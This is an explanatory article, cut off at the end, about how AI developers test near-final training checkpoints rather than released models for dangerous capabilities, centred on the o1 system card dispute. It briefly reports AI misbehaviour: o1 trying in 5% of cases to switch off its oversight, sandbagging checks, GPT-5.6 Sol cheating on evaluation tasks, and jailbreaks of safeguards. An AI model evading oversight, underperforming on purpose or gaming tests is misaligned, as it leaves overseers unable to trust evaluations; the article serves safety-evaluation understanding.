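# Testing training checkpoints instead of the released AI model for dangerous capabilities

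## From training checkpoint to released model

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers call these dangerous capability tests. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts. The developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint, or snapshot.

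Thorough tests take time, so developers often run them on a near-final checkpoint, a version saved late in training that they keep changing before release. The released model, meaning the weights and default settings that users get, may then differ from the one tested for the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. When OpenAI (2024) released o1, it reported risk results for a near-final checkpoint, and people disputed whether those results applied to the released model. How much two versions can differ depends on what happens to a model between the start of training and release.

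### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to follow because the institute published checkpoints from every stage along with their scores. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days. The scores come from ordinary tests of math, programming and science, so they can show how abilities change during training, but they don't measure danger.

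Pretraining took most of the time, about 47 days with two short follow-on stages. The model learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. The resulting base model holds much of the finished model's factual knowledge, including hazardous facts where the training text contained them, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. A dangerous capability test at this point therefore tends to give a low score that has little to do with what the weights contain.

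Ettinger and colleagues then spent a day and a half on "midtraining", using material rich in math, code and question answering, and the composite math score rose from 48.4 to 69.7. The next step, about a day of training on long documents, lowered it to 61.4, while the code score stayed at 39.7. Together these steps took two or three days out of 56, so a developer would have predicted the changes in math ability poorly from the amount of training left.

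Post-training covers everything after the base model and took about nine days. It began with instruction training, in which the model learned to imitate some 2.25 million worked responses to requests. Next, preference tuning trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempted tasks, mostly ones with checkable answers, and training strengthened whatever led to good results. After the first release, the institute continued the same reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

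| Test (higher is better) | After instruction training | After preference tuning | Olmo 3 Think, first release | Olmo 3.1 Think, longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
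| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The extra 21 days added 20 points on one test and nothing on another. The small drop on GPQA is no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs. Scores were still rising when Ettinger and colleagues ran out of computing power and stopped. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also found that the capabilities of a much larger open model kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no plateau. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers a subject closer to real danger, comparing a cybersecurity model before and after reinforcement learning. The gains were largest on security tasks that need extended analysis, and a few other scores fell slightly. If a developer freezes its test version while reinforcement learning is still running, the released model will probably be more capable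 than the tested one, mainly at tasks that need long reasoning.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, has the opposite effect. It doesn't have to be a separate stage; Olmo's developers, for example, mixed roughly 86,000 safety examples into instruction training. The developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, ended with a separate alignment stage after reinforcement learning and preference tuning, according to the list of checkpoints in *Represented but misread* (2026).

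Refusal does not grow steadily either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Olmo 3 a set of harmful requests at each training stage and counted unsafe answers. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. In the conversational version, the rate fell to 3.0% after instruction training, rose with preference tuning, and ended at 3.9%. The reasoning version ended at 7.6%.

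Most dangerous capability tests count a refusal as a failure, so refusal training can lower a model's score without reducing its ability. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests when both models were tested without safeguards, but that the two were comparable when tested with safeguards. Comparing the models only with safeguards would have missed the improvement.

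### Helpful-only models and propensity

Developers get around refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version they train to follow instructions but not to refuse. In its o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) called such versions "pre-mitigation" and said that their post-training differs from that of the launched models. A helpful-only model is a side branch of the training run that developers don't release to ordinary users. They use its score to estimate what the released model could do if somebody got past its refusals.

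Testing checkpoints rests on a distinction between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits Shevlane and colleagues (2023) with separating the two kinds of test, and adds that success at a task reveals little about when a system would attempt it. The distinction also affects scoring. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, scores knowledge, resistance to misuse and severity of harm separately, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse, or refuse most requests and give usable help on the few it answers.

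A developer cannot rely on refusals, because users look for ways around them and, where the weights are public, anyone can train them away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in a test of covert influence campaigns, the fully trained model kept refusing the tasks, so its result did not show what it could do. The helpful-only version attempted them but remained well below the level needed to run an operation on its own.

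### Settings that change a score without more training

The weights are fixed once training stops, but test results can still change. A developer usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt.

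Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before answering, matters in a similar way. Latif and colleagues switched the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. Unsafe answers rose at all four sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% in one of the small models and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. Those figures measure propensity. For capability, more effort is usually expected to raise scores, and companies market it that way. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*, mostly with approval, that GPT-5.5-Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power per answer, and that OpenAI tests it separately only where it expects the difference to matter. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 went further with a setting called Ultra, which lets the model start sub-agents, copies that work on parts of a task.

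Tools such as web search or the ability to run code generally raise capability scores too. Compression lowers them, if it has any visible effect. To serve a model cheaply, a developer may round its weights to fewer digits, as Reflection AI did for Beam, and this normally reduces accuracy slightly. Scores can also depend on the safeguards around the weights. Anthropic released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. A score for that model means little unless the reader knows which configuration was tested.

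### How a test result meets a threshold

A dangerous capability test gives the model a task that stands in for a step toward real harm. In a biology test, the model may have to answer questions about practical laboratory skills, and in a cybersecurity test, it may have to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards.

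Developers describe capability thresholds in words. Anthropic's CB-1 covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Its CB-2 covers a model that can substitute for the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. No test score corresponds directly to either description. For o3-mini, OpenAI mapped the results of what it called indicator tests to risk levels. When a result reached or approached the mark for a level, an internal Safety Advisory Group studied the evidence and decided the rating. The group rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI then allowed itself to release a model.

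Some of these judgments rest on what a model failed to do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) puts the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model that fails a task may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, barring luck or prior exposure to the answers.

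Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or extra training. Much of it involves scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the testing organization Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. OpenAI used extra training to estimate the worst that a skilled misuser could get out of its open model gpt-oss-120b, running additional reinforcement learning with a web browser on a near-final checkpoint. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one biology test and trailed it on the rest. Rival open models did not get this extra training, and the paper acknowledges that their scores understate what they could do.

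A little notation shows what a test can establish. Write s(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation method e. The capability that matters for safety is the best score under any method that a determined user might find:

C(M) = max s(M, e), over all methods e.

A developer can try only some of the methods, so its best score is a lower bound on C(M), the maximum over all of them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes this argument about developers' tests in general, and OpenAI said much the same of its own o3-mini results. But concluding that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound, which depends on an assumption about how much capability the elicitation missed.

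Testing a checkpoint adds another assumption, about how later training changed the model's capability. Suppose a developer tests checkpoint K and releases model R. If later training only added ability, K's score is still a lower bound on C(R), but a looser one. If later training removed some ability, the score may not be a lower bound. It does not establish an upper bound in either case. The difference in measured capability between the tested and released versions is called the checkpoint-to-release gap, and it adds to whatever elicitation missed. Some developers allow for both with a safety buffer, an alarm level set below the real threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail on how they decide that a buffer is wide enough.

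The lower-bound rule has exceptions because a model can score too high if test questions resemble its pretraining data, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A model can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A lower bound also leaves open whether the model has dangerous capabilities beyond those the test found.

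### Where the tests fall in a release

Practice varies between companies, but a typical release runs roughly in this order.

| Point in time | Version | Tests and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| During post-training | Successive checkpoints, some of them helpful-only | The developer runs automated tests and watches the trend |
| Weeks before release | Near-final checkpoint | Outside testers get access; the developer runs slower tests, such as studies with human participants |
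| Shortly before release | Release candidate | The developer finishes or repeats tests, compares the results with its thresholds and decides whether to release |
| Release day | Released model | The developer publishes the system card |
| Afterwards | Updated versions | Outsiders can test the public model; the developer may publish a further card |

On January 4, 2025, Gray Swan opened a near-final checkpoint of OpenAI's o3-mini to outsiders who tried to break its safeguards. OpenAI then made what it described as small further improvements in post-training and launched the model on January 31. Its outside testing and two persuasion studies with human participants used the earlier version, while its other tests used the final one. OpenAI judged that the earlier conclusions still held. In its Opus 5 card, Anthropic described testing several snapshots during training and basing its final judgment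 on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Models can also change after release. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a separate card for updated versions of two existing models.

Some argue that developers should run their main tests on a checkpoint before training ends, while they can still act on the results, and then confirm that the conclusions hold for the released model. Critics answer that only tests of the released weights can support a claim about the model people will use. Others think developers should test several versions, including helpful-only ones, and judge the released model by the highest score any version reaches.

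## The dispute over OpenAI's o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, as the successor to o1-preview, released that September. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1 system card included results from what OpenAI calls preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomous action. On several of them, o1 scored lower than o1-preview. This puzzled people who found the new model plainly better in use, and an OpenAI employee soon explained that the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint.

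### What OpenAI disclosed at release

On December 6, the card did not list the versions OpenAI had tested. Near the start, OpenAI wrote that its results concerned the whole o1 family and that exact figures for the model in production "may vary slightly". OpenAI had used the same caveat in its September card for o1-preview, so readers had no reason to infer a particular change to o1 from it.

The system card did disclose elsewhere that some tests used earlier versions of the model. Red teamers, outside experts who probe a model for dangerous behavior, tested "various snapshots" between October and early December. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had "an earlier checkpoint". On page 15 of 49, just before the preparedness results, OpenAI wrote that the model it had tested as o1 was "a near-final, post-mitigation model". Post-mitigation means it had already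 gone through safety training. OpenAI did not say how old this checkpoint was, what training had followed it, or whether the released model was likely to score higher.

In September, OpenAI had also evaluated a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview. But according to a note in the December card's section on persuasion, the o1-preview results in that card came from the final checkpoint. The card therefore compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1, which would make o1 look less capable if late training improves performance.

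### The scores that puzzled readers

OpenAI tested o1's cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag tasks, exercises from hacking competitions in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. It gave o1 more than a hundred tasks at three levels of difficulty and a standard set of hacking tools. The model had twelve attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

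| Test | o1, near-final checkpoint | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| Capture the flag, collegiate level | 13% | 25% |
| Capture the flag, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions; at least a bronze medal in ten attempts) | 24% | 37% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| BioLP-Bench (troubleshooting laboratory protocols) | 33–34% | 36% |

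OpenAI does not use the high-school tasks in its risk evaluations, so only the two scores of 13% counted among the hacking results for o1's rating. OpenAI rated o1 Low for cybersecurity, the same as o1-preview.

OpenAI attributed the gap in hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, and said that o1 often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly. In tests like these, software runs the model's output as a command, so a model that picks the right attack but writes the command in the wrong format gets no credit.

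The other scores fit that explanation fairly well. o1 had a similar shortfall on MLE-bench, where the model has to build and debug a working system over many steps. The two models were nearly level on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI left empty answers out of the average unless all five attempts at a problem came back empty, so some formatting failures didn't lower the score. On 25 multiple-choice puzzles from trading firms' competitions, o1 beat every other model in the comparison. So o1 seems to have reasoned at least as well as o1-preview but handled tools worse. However, OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown of the failed attempts by cause, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap came from problems with following instructions.

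Twelve attempts per task might seem enough to wash such errors out. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in twelve is

1 − (1 − p)^12.

Suppose that formatting errors spoil half of all attempts at random, which halves p. For a task with p = 50%, the chance of at least one success drops from near certainty to 97%. For a task with p = 5%, it drops from 46% to 26%. These numbers are invented, but in general such errors lower the success rate most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where a tester would first see a dangerous ability emerging.

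### What the outside testers found

METR ran o1 as an agent, a model that acts step by step using software tools, on a varied set of long tasks. With METR's basic scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffolding, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step. With that change o1 did about as well as people who had two hours per task, and better than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The comparison flatters o1 somewhat, because Sonnet was still using the basic scaffolding.)

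Even after the adaptation, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 used the tools incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model to use. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not consider the two-hour result a good upper bound on the performance that further work could get from o1. It also noted that o1 had solved a task in which the agent must work out the hidden rules of an environment by experiment. METR had not seen any public model do this.

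A spurious failure is not evidence of a limit on the model's abilities, though the model might still have failed later in the task for a real reason. If o1 had failed 60 of 100 attempts, only about 18 of those failures would have shown something it couldn't do.

The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also reported faults in tool calling and output formatting when they jointly tested o1 before its release. They said they tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model. To work around the faults, they tried o1 on a development set of tasks, read the results, rewrote prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. They ran the full tests, fixed more faults and ran them again. They still warned that a version "better optimized for tool use" might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions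 of o1.

The institutes' hacking results were mixed. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and o1 solved 45% of them within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. On OpenAI's own tasks, o1 had done worse than o1-preview, one of the institutes' comparison models. But the ten-point gap on Cybench is only four tasks, and the standard error on the 45% is about 8 points by the institutes' formula. The British institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private. At the technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model, and at the next level up both solved 46%.

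These figures don't settle whether the early o1 was better at hacking. But the testers had spent time fixing the tool problems, so the figures are probably closer to o1's real ability than they would have been without those fixes. It is hard to know which checkpoint the figures describe. In one place US AISI and UK AISI call it a version of o1 released on December 5, and in another a pre-deployment version without the full safeguards. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its card but left out the results.

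### The critics and an employee's replies

Almost immediately, Dylan Patel, who writes about the chip industry, pointed out on social media that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the weights too far or cut the model's thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. He wrote that the released o1 should be better than the checkpoint behind the MLE-bench scores, and that he was "not entirely sure" why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better. In another thread he said that the preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well.

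The most detailed criticism came from thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, which quotes these exchanges. His first draft took the scores at face value, but he then refused to believe them because they made o1 look no better than its predecessor. He rewrote the post after learning about the checkpoint. He accused OpenAI of explaining its results badly and of publishing results for the wrong model. He wrote that OpenAI might never have tested the released model in many of the ways people rely on to judge whether a release is safe. He also thought the scores were too low even for a weaker checkpoint, which he took as a sign of poor elicitation.

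Thezvi wanted to know who had tested the released version of o1 and how long OpenAI had kept the model unchanged before release. He also asked about o1 pro, a setting that uses more computing power per answer. The card had no separate results for o1 pro, which may or may not count as a different model. On December 11 he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released models. By the afternoon of December 13 he had received no substantive answer.

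Two of thezvi's guesses conflicted with OpenAI's account. Both mistakes were easy to make because the card didn't list a model version for each result. He assumed that METR had tested the final o1, because METR's results were so much stronger than OpenAI's, but METR had tested an earlier checkpoint. He also assumed that the refusal and jailbreak scores came from the earlier checkpoint, but OpenAI later attributed them to the release version. One of those scores was for StrongReject, a benchmark of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), where a higher number means better resistance. In the December 5 card, o1-preview scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.72. thezvi called this substantial backsliding and hoped that the released model had reversed it, but by OpenAI's later account, 0.72 was the released model's score.

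thezvi went too far in saying that the hacking result was completely obsolete and "tells us nothing", since an earlier checkpoint's score can still serve as a lower bound for the release. His more important point was that judging a model safe requires an upper bound.

Someone on social media told roon that his claim was unverifiable and asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. He replied that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards than before. He added that preparedness evaluations exist to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to show off their capabilities. But that purpose makes an outdated checkpoint harder to defend, because a safety test that understates a model's abilities can lead the company to release it with too few safeguards.

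### The correction of December 19

OpenAI launched an improved o1 on December 17. Two days later it added a section called "Scope of testing" to the system card. There OpenAI said that the preparedness evaluations and the external red teaming had used a near-final checkpoint. The safety evaluations (refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts and bias), the checks on o1's reasoning and the multilingual tests had used the version released on December 5.

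In the added section, OpenAI also described the changes made in between as "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions, and noted that the base model had stayed the same. It "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable for these improvements," but did not publish any scores or reasoning behind that decision.

In a footnote, OpenAI excluded the December 17 model from the card. OpenAI had therefore already replaced the version the card described by the time readers learned which version each test had used. The footnote suggests that OpenAI's assurance does not extend to the newer model, although the main text refers to improvements between the near-final checkpoint and "the releases thereafter", and the plural could be read as including it.

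The corrected card still contained inconsistencies and unexplained changes. OpenAI now stated that external red teaming was done on one near-final checkpoint, but its description of that work still referred to various snapshots and to METR's earlier checkpoint. OpenAI had checked o1's reasoning with an automated search for deception in a large set of answers, and it still described those answers as coming from o1-preview. In examples from Apollo Research, which tested o1 for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share), the model's label changed from "o1" to "o1-redteam". The StrongReject score for o1-preview changed from 0.84 to 0.66, which made o1's score an improvement over o1-preview's instead of a decline, and none of the card's footnotes explains the change. The page is still dated December 5.

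The list of two checkpoints also omits the helpful-only ("pre-mitigation") version of o1 that OpenAI used for some of its weapons tests. Outside experts tested that version on 34 scenarios about designing new chemical or biological threats, and nine specialists held 42 conversations with it about radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group first rated the pre-mitigation model Medium overall, then gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings as a precaution. OpenAI did not say at what point in training the pre-mitigation version branched off, so the correction does not show how close it was to the released model.

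### Did the earlier results still apply?

OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. It blamed o1's low hacking scores on poor instruction following, said it had improved instruction following before release, and still held that the earlier results applied. If OpenAI was right about the cause of the low scores, the released o1 should have done better on the hacking tasks than the card reports, as roon in effect said it would.

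The claims are consistent if "applicable" refers to the risk ratings and not to the scores. o1-preview solved 25% of the collegiate tasks and 16% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated it Low for cybersecurity. Better instruction following could therefore have raised o1's scores to o1-preview's level without changing o1's rating. The argument is stronger for biology, where OpenAI relied mainly on written questions and conversations with experts. Training a model to follow formats doesn't teach it much virology, and small formatting errors matter little when an expert reads the answer.

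The argument is weaker where a model has to act on its own. Nothing guaranteed that o1's gains would stop at o1-preview's level. METR's estimate of spurious failures and the American institute's Cybench result both suggest that the near-final checkpoint had abilities it struggled to use. OpenAI's remark that the base model had not changed does little to rule out further gains, because Olmo 3 became much better at following precise instructions during its extra reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model. The late training was most likely to affect OpenAI's ratings of Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy, because those ratings depended on tests in which o1 had to use tools.

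Apollo Research's judgment has the same weakness. Apollo found that o1, when strongly told to pursue a goal, tried in 5% of cases to switch off what it took to be its oversight. It thought catastrophic results were unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent. However, a model that follows instructions and formats better is usually a more capable agent. The late training might also have changed the 5% rate, but nobody published a comparison with the released model. Apollo's scenarios began with an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs, so a model that follows instructions better could have schemed more often, or less often if it gave more weight to the developers' intentions.

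OpenAI could have answered part of the question with a bridging test, a small repeat test on the released model to check that earlier results still hold. Its account of which version each test used includes no test run on both. Some tests would have taken a lot of expert time to repeat. Grading o1's biology answers took 46 expert evaluators and thousands of comparisons, and in another study six biologists worked with the model for a week. Hacking tasks would have been easier to repeat because software can check whether an agent has found the flag. Rerunning the collegiate and professional tasks would have shown directly whether the instruction-following explanation was right. OpenAI could also have used a large rise in scores to decide which other tests to repeat.

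None of this is evidence that the released o1 crossed a threshold that should have stopped its release. o1 was already rated Medium overall. Correcting a mistaken Low in cybersecurity or autonomy to Medium would have changed that category's rating in the card and perhaps prompted more safeguards, but only a rating of High would have blocked the model. None of the outside testers reported anything at that level. Even thezvi wrote that he would be surprised if o1 turned out to be High, though not if it deserved Medium in more areas. He worried more that testing an early checkpoint with weak elicitation could cause a later model that deserved High to be rated Medium.

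### How OpenAI reported o3-mini

OpenAI's next card in the series, for o3-mini, identified the tested versions when it was first published in January 2025. The table compares it with the corrected o1 card.

| Tests | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and jailbreak resistance (OpenAI's own tests) | Release version | Final version |
| Outside red teaming | Near-final checkpoint, with earlier snapshots for some testers | Near-final checkpoint |
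| Preparedness tests, apart from persuasion studies with people | Near-final checkpoint | Final version |
| Persuasion studies with human participants | Near-final checkpoint | Near-final checkpoint |
| When OpenAI named the version behind each test | Two weeks after release | At release |

The o3-mini tests that still used the earlier checkpoint depend on people and take longer to repeat. For one of o1's persuasion studies, for instance, OpenAI collected 3,000 human ratings of arguments. Criticism of tests on earlier checkpoints continued after the change, and the Financial Times reported on it in April 2025.

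## The case for testing before training is finished

Studies with human participants, like those OpenAI ran on an earlier checkpoint of o3-mini, take weeks. A developer that waits for the final weights before starting them has to delay the model's release until they end. Results that arrive on release day also come too late to shape the model's safeguards or to prevent harm the model may already have caused inside the company.

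### Slow tests need a head start

OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. Its red teamers for GPT-4o tested successive snapshots from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, though this was not independent testing because Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from published documents with the help of an AI model, spot-checked them, and advises readers to consult the originals.

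Software tests need preparation too. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on November 4, 2025. Its staff read many of the checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks, some of which assumed tools that the agent didn't have. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Dropping the seven tasks raised the model's estimated horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The review was still useful when a newer checkpoint arrived, because the faults were in the tasks.

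METR received the newer checkpoint on November 7, and on November 11 OpenAI told METR to treat it as final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. It would have struggled to do this if it had first seen the model on November 12.

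### How long outside testers have had

The table lists cases from 2025 and 2026 with known dates. The GPT-4.5 dates come from OpenAI's system card (2025) and METR. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dates come from METR's log and OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). The GPT-5.5 dates come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The other rows rely on the documents that miclchen quotes.

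| Model | Outside tester | First access | Results | Release | Days from first access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | About February 20, 2025, to an earlier checkpoint | Access lasted 7 days | February 27, 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | METR | July 10, 2025, to a first checkpoint | Preliminary results August 1 | August 7, 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | September 22, 2025, to an early snapshot | Date not published | September 29, 2025 | 7 |
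| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 4, 2025, to an early checkpoint; November 7 to the final one | Preliminary report November 14 | November 19, 2025 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | November 13, 2025 | Testing lasted 8 days | November 24, 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | January 24, 2026, to one checkpoint; January 26 to another | No formal assessment | February 5, 2026 | 12 |
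| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2, 2026, to two pre-release checkpoints | Access ended April 9 | April 23, 2026 | 21 |

The last column overstates the time testers had. SecureBio lost access two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out, and UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The sources also sometimes disagree. OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. Many developers publish no dates, so these cases may not be typical.

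Still, most of these windows are short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. Only GPT-5's window is that long, and only if every working day up to the release counts. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, credited increased access to the model and better methods for a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed with past models. As part of that evaluation, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and got OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about how far the results could be trusted.

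Shorter testing windows limit what evaluators can do. For GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI described as quick experiments, using scaffolding optimized for o1. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the only case in the table with a public record that the tester received the final checkpoint before release. METR (2026) also had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), but its June 26 report gives no access dates. METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated September 22, 2026.

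### Safeguards take time to build

A developer that learns of a dangerous ability needs time to respond. It may have to train the model to resist misuse, build filters around it, or decide which customers can use which features. Most of this work depends on knowing what the model can do, and much of it requires a version of the model to work with.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. Human testers worked alongside the search, and OpenAI kept testing during the preview period. The automated search would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s, so a company with that many chips that started only after freezing the weights would have to either delay the release by about a month or search much less.

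GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has designated as reaching its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI announced in the same week that it would limit the most powerful cyber features to a small group of trusted testers. It also strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and trained the model to better withstand jailbreaks. These steps required OpenAI to judge Astra's capabilities well before launch.

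GPT-5.5 shows what happens when the fixing runs late. OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem in the model's cyber safeguards and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word for it. An earlier start would have left more time for the repair and for somebody else to check it. (The case is also evidence for testing at the end, since a test of any earlier configuration would not have covered the fix.)

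### Warnings before a threshold

A capability threshold works as a warning only if the developer sees the model approaching it. The arithmetic is simple if capability grows at a steady rate. Let T be the threshold, d the time in which capability doubles, and w the time the developer needs to prepare. The alarm then has to sound at

A = T × 2^(−w/d).

If preparation takes two months (an invented figure), the alarm should be set at 82% of the threshold when time horizons double every seven months, and at 71% when they double every four months. In late 2025, METR was working with both doubling times, seven months as the longer-run trend and four months as the more recent one.

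Measurement error matters more than two months of capability growth. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end is more than twice the central estimate, whereas two months of growth on the faster trend multiplies the horizon by 1.4. A developer that ran one test just before release and got a result near its threshold couldn't tell whether the model had already crossed it.

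Repeated measurements help because each can be checked against the trend. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training, on early post-trained checkpoints, and on the launched model. It has also proposed safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, for models still in training. METR uses the trend to estimate what later models could do. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates in time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release, and projected forward from that date. The 97.5th percentile of the projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR used 20 hours as its bound to allow for other ways of calculating the projection, and judged that models at that level would still be unlikely to speed up AI research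 tenfold and very unlikely to replicate themselves out of control.

Such forecasts depend on there being no sudden breakthrough, as METR pointed out, and on the measurements staying usable. By June 2026, the second condition was in doubt. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of its tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same basic scaffolding. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. The trend can also jump within a single training run, as Olmo 3's math score did in midtraining, so an early checkpoint may give little warning of later jumps. This is a reason to test more often during training, not to wait until the end.

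### Harm before release

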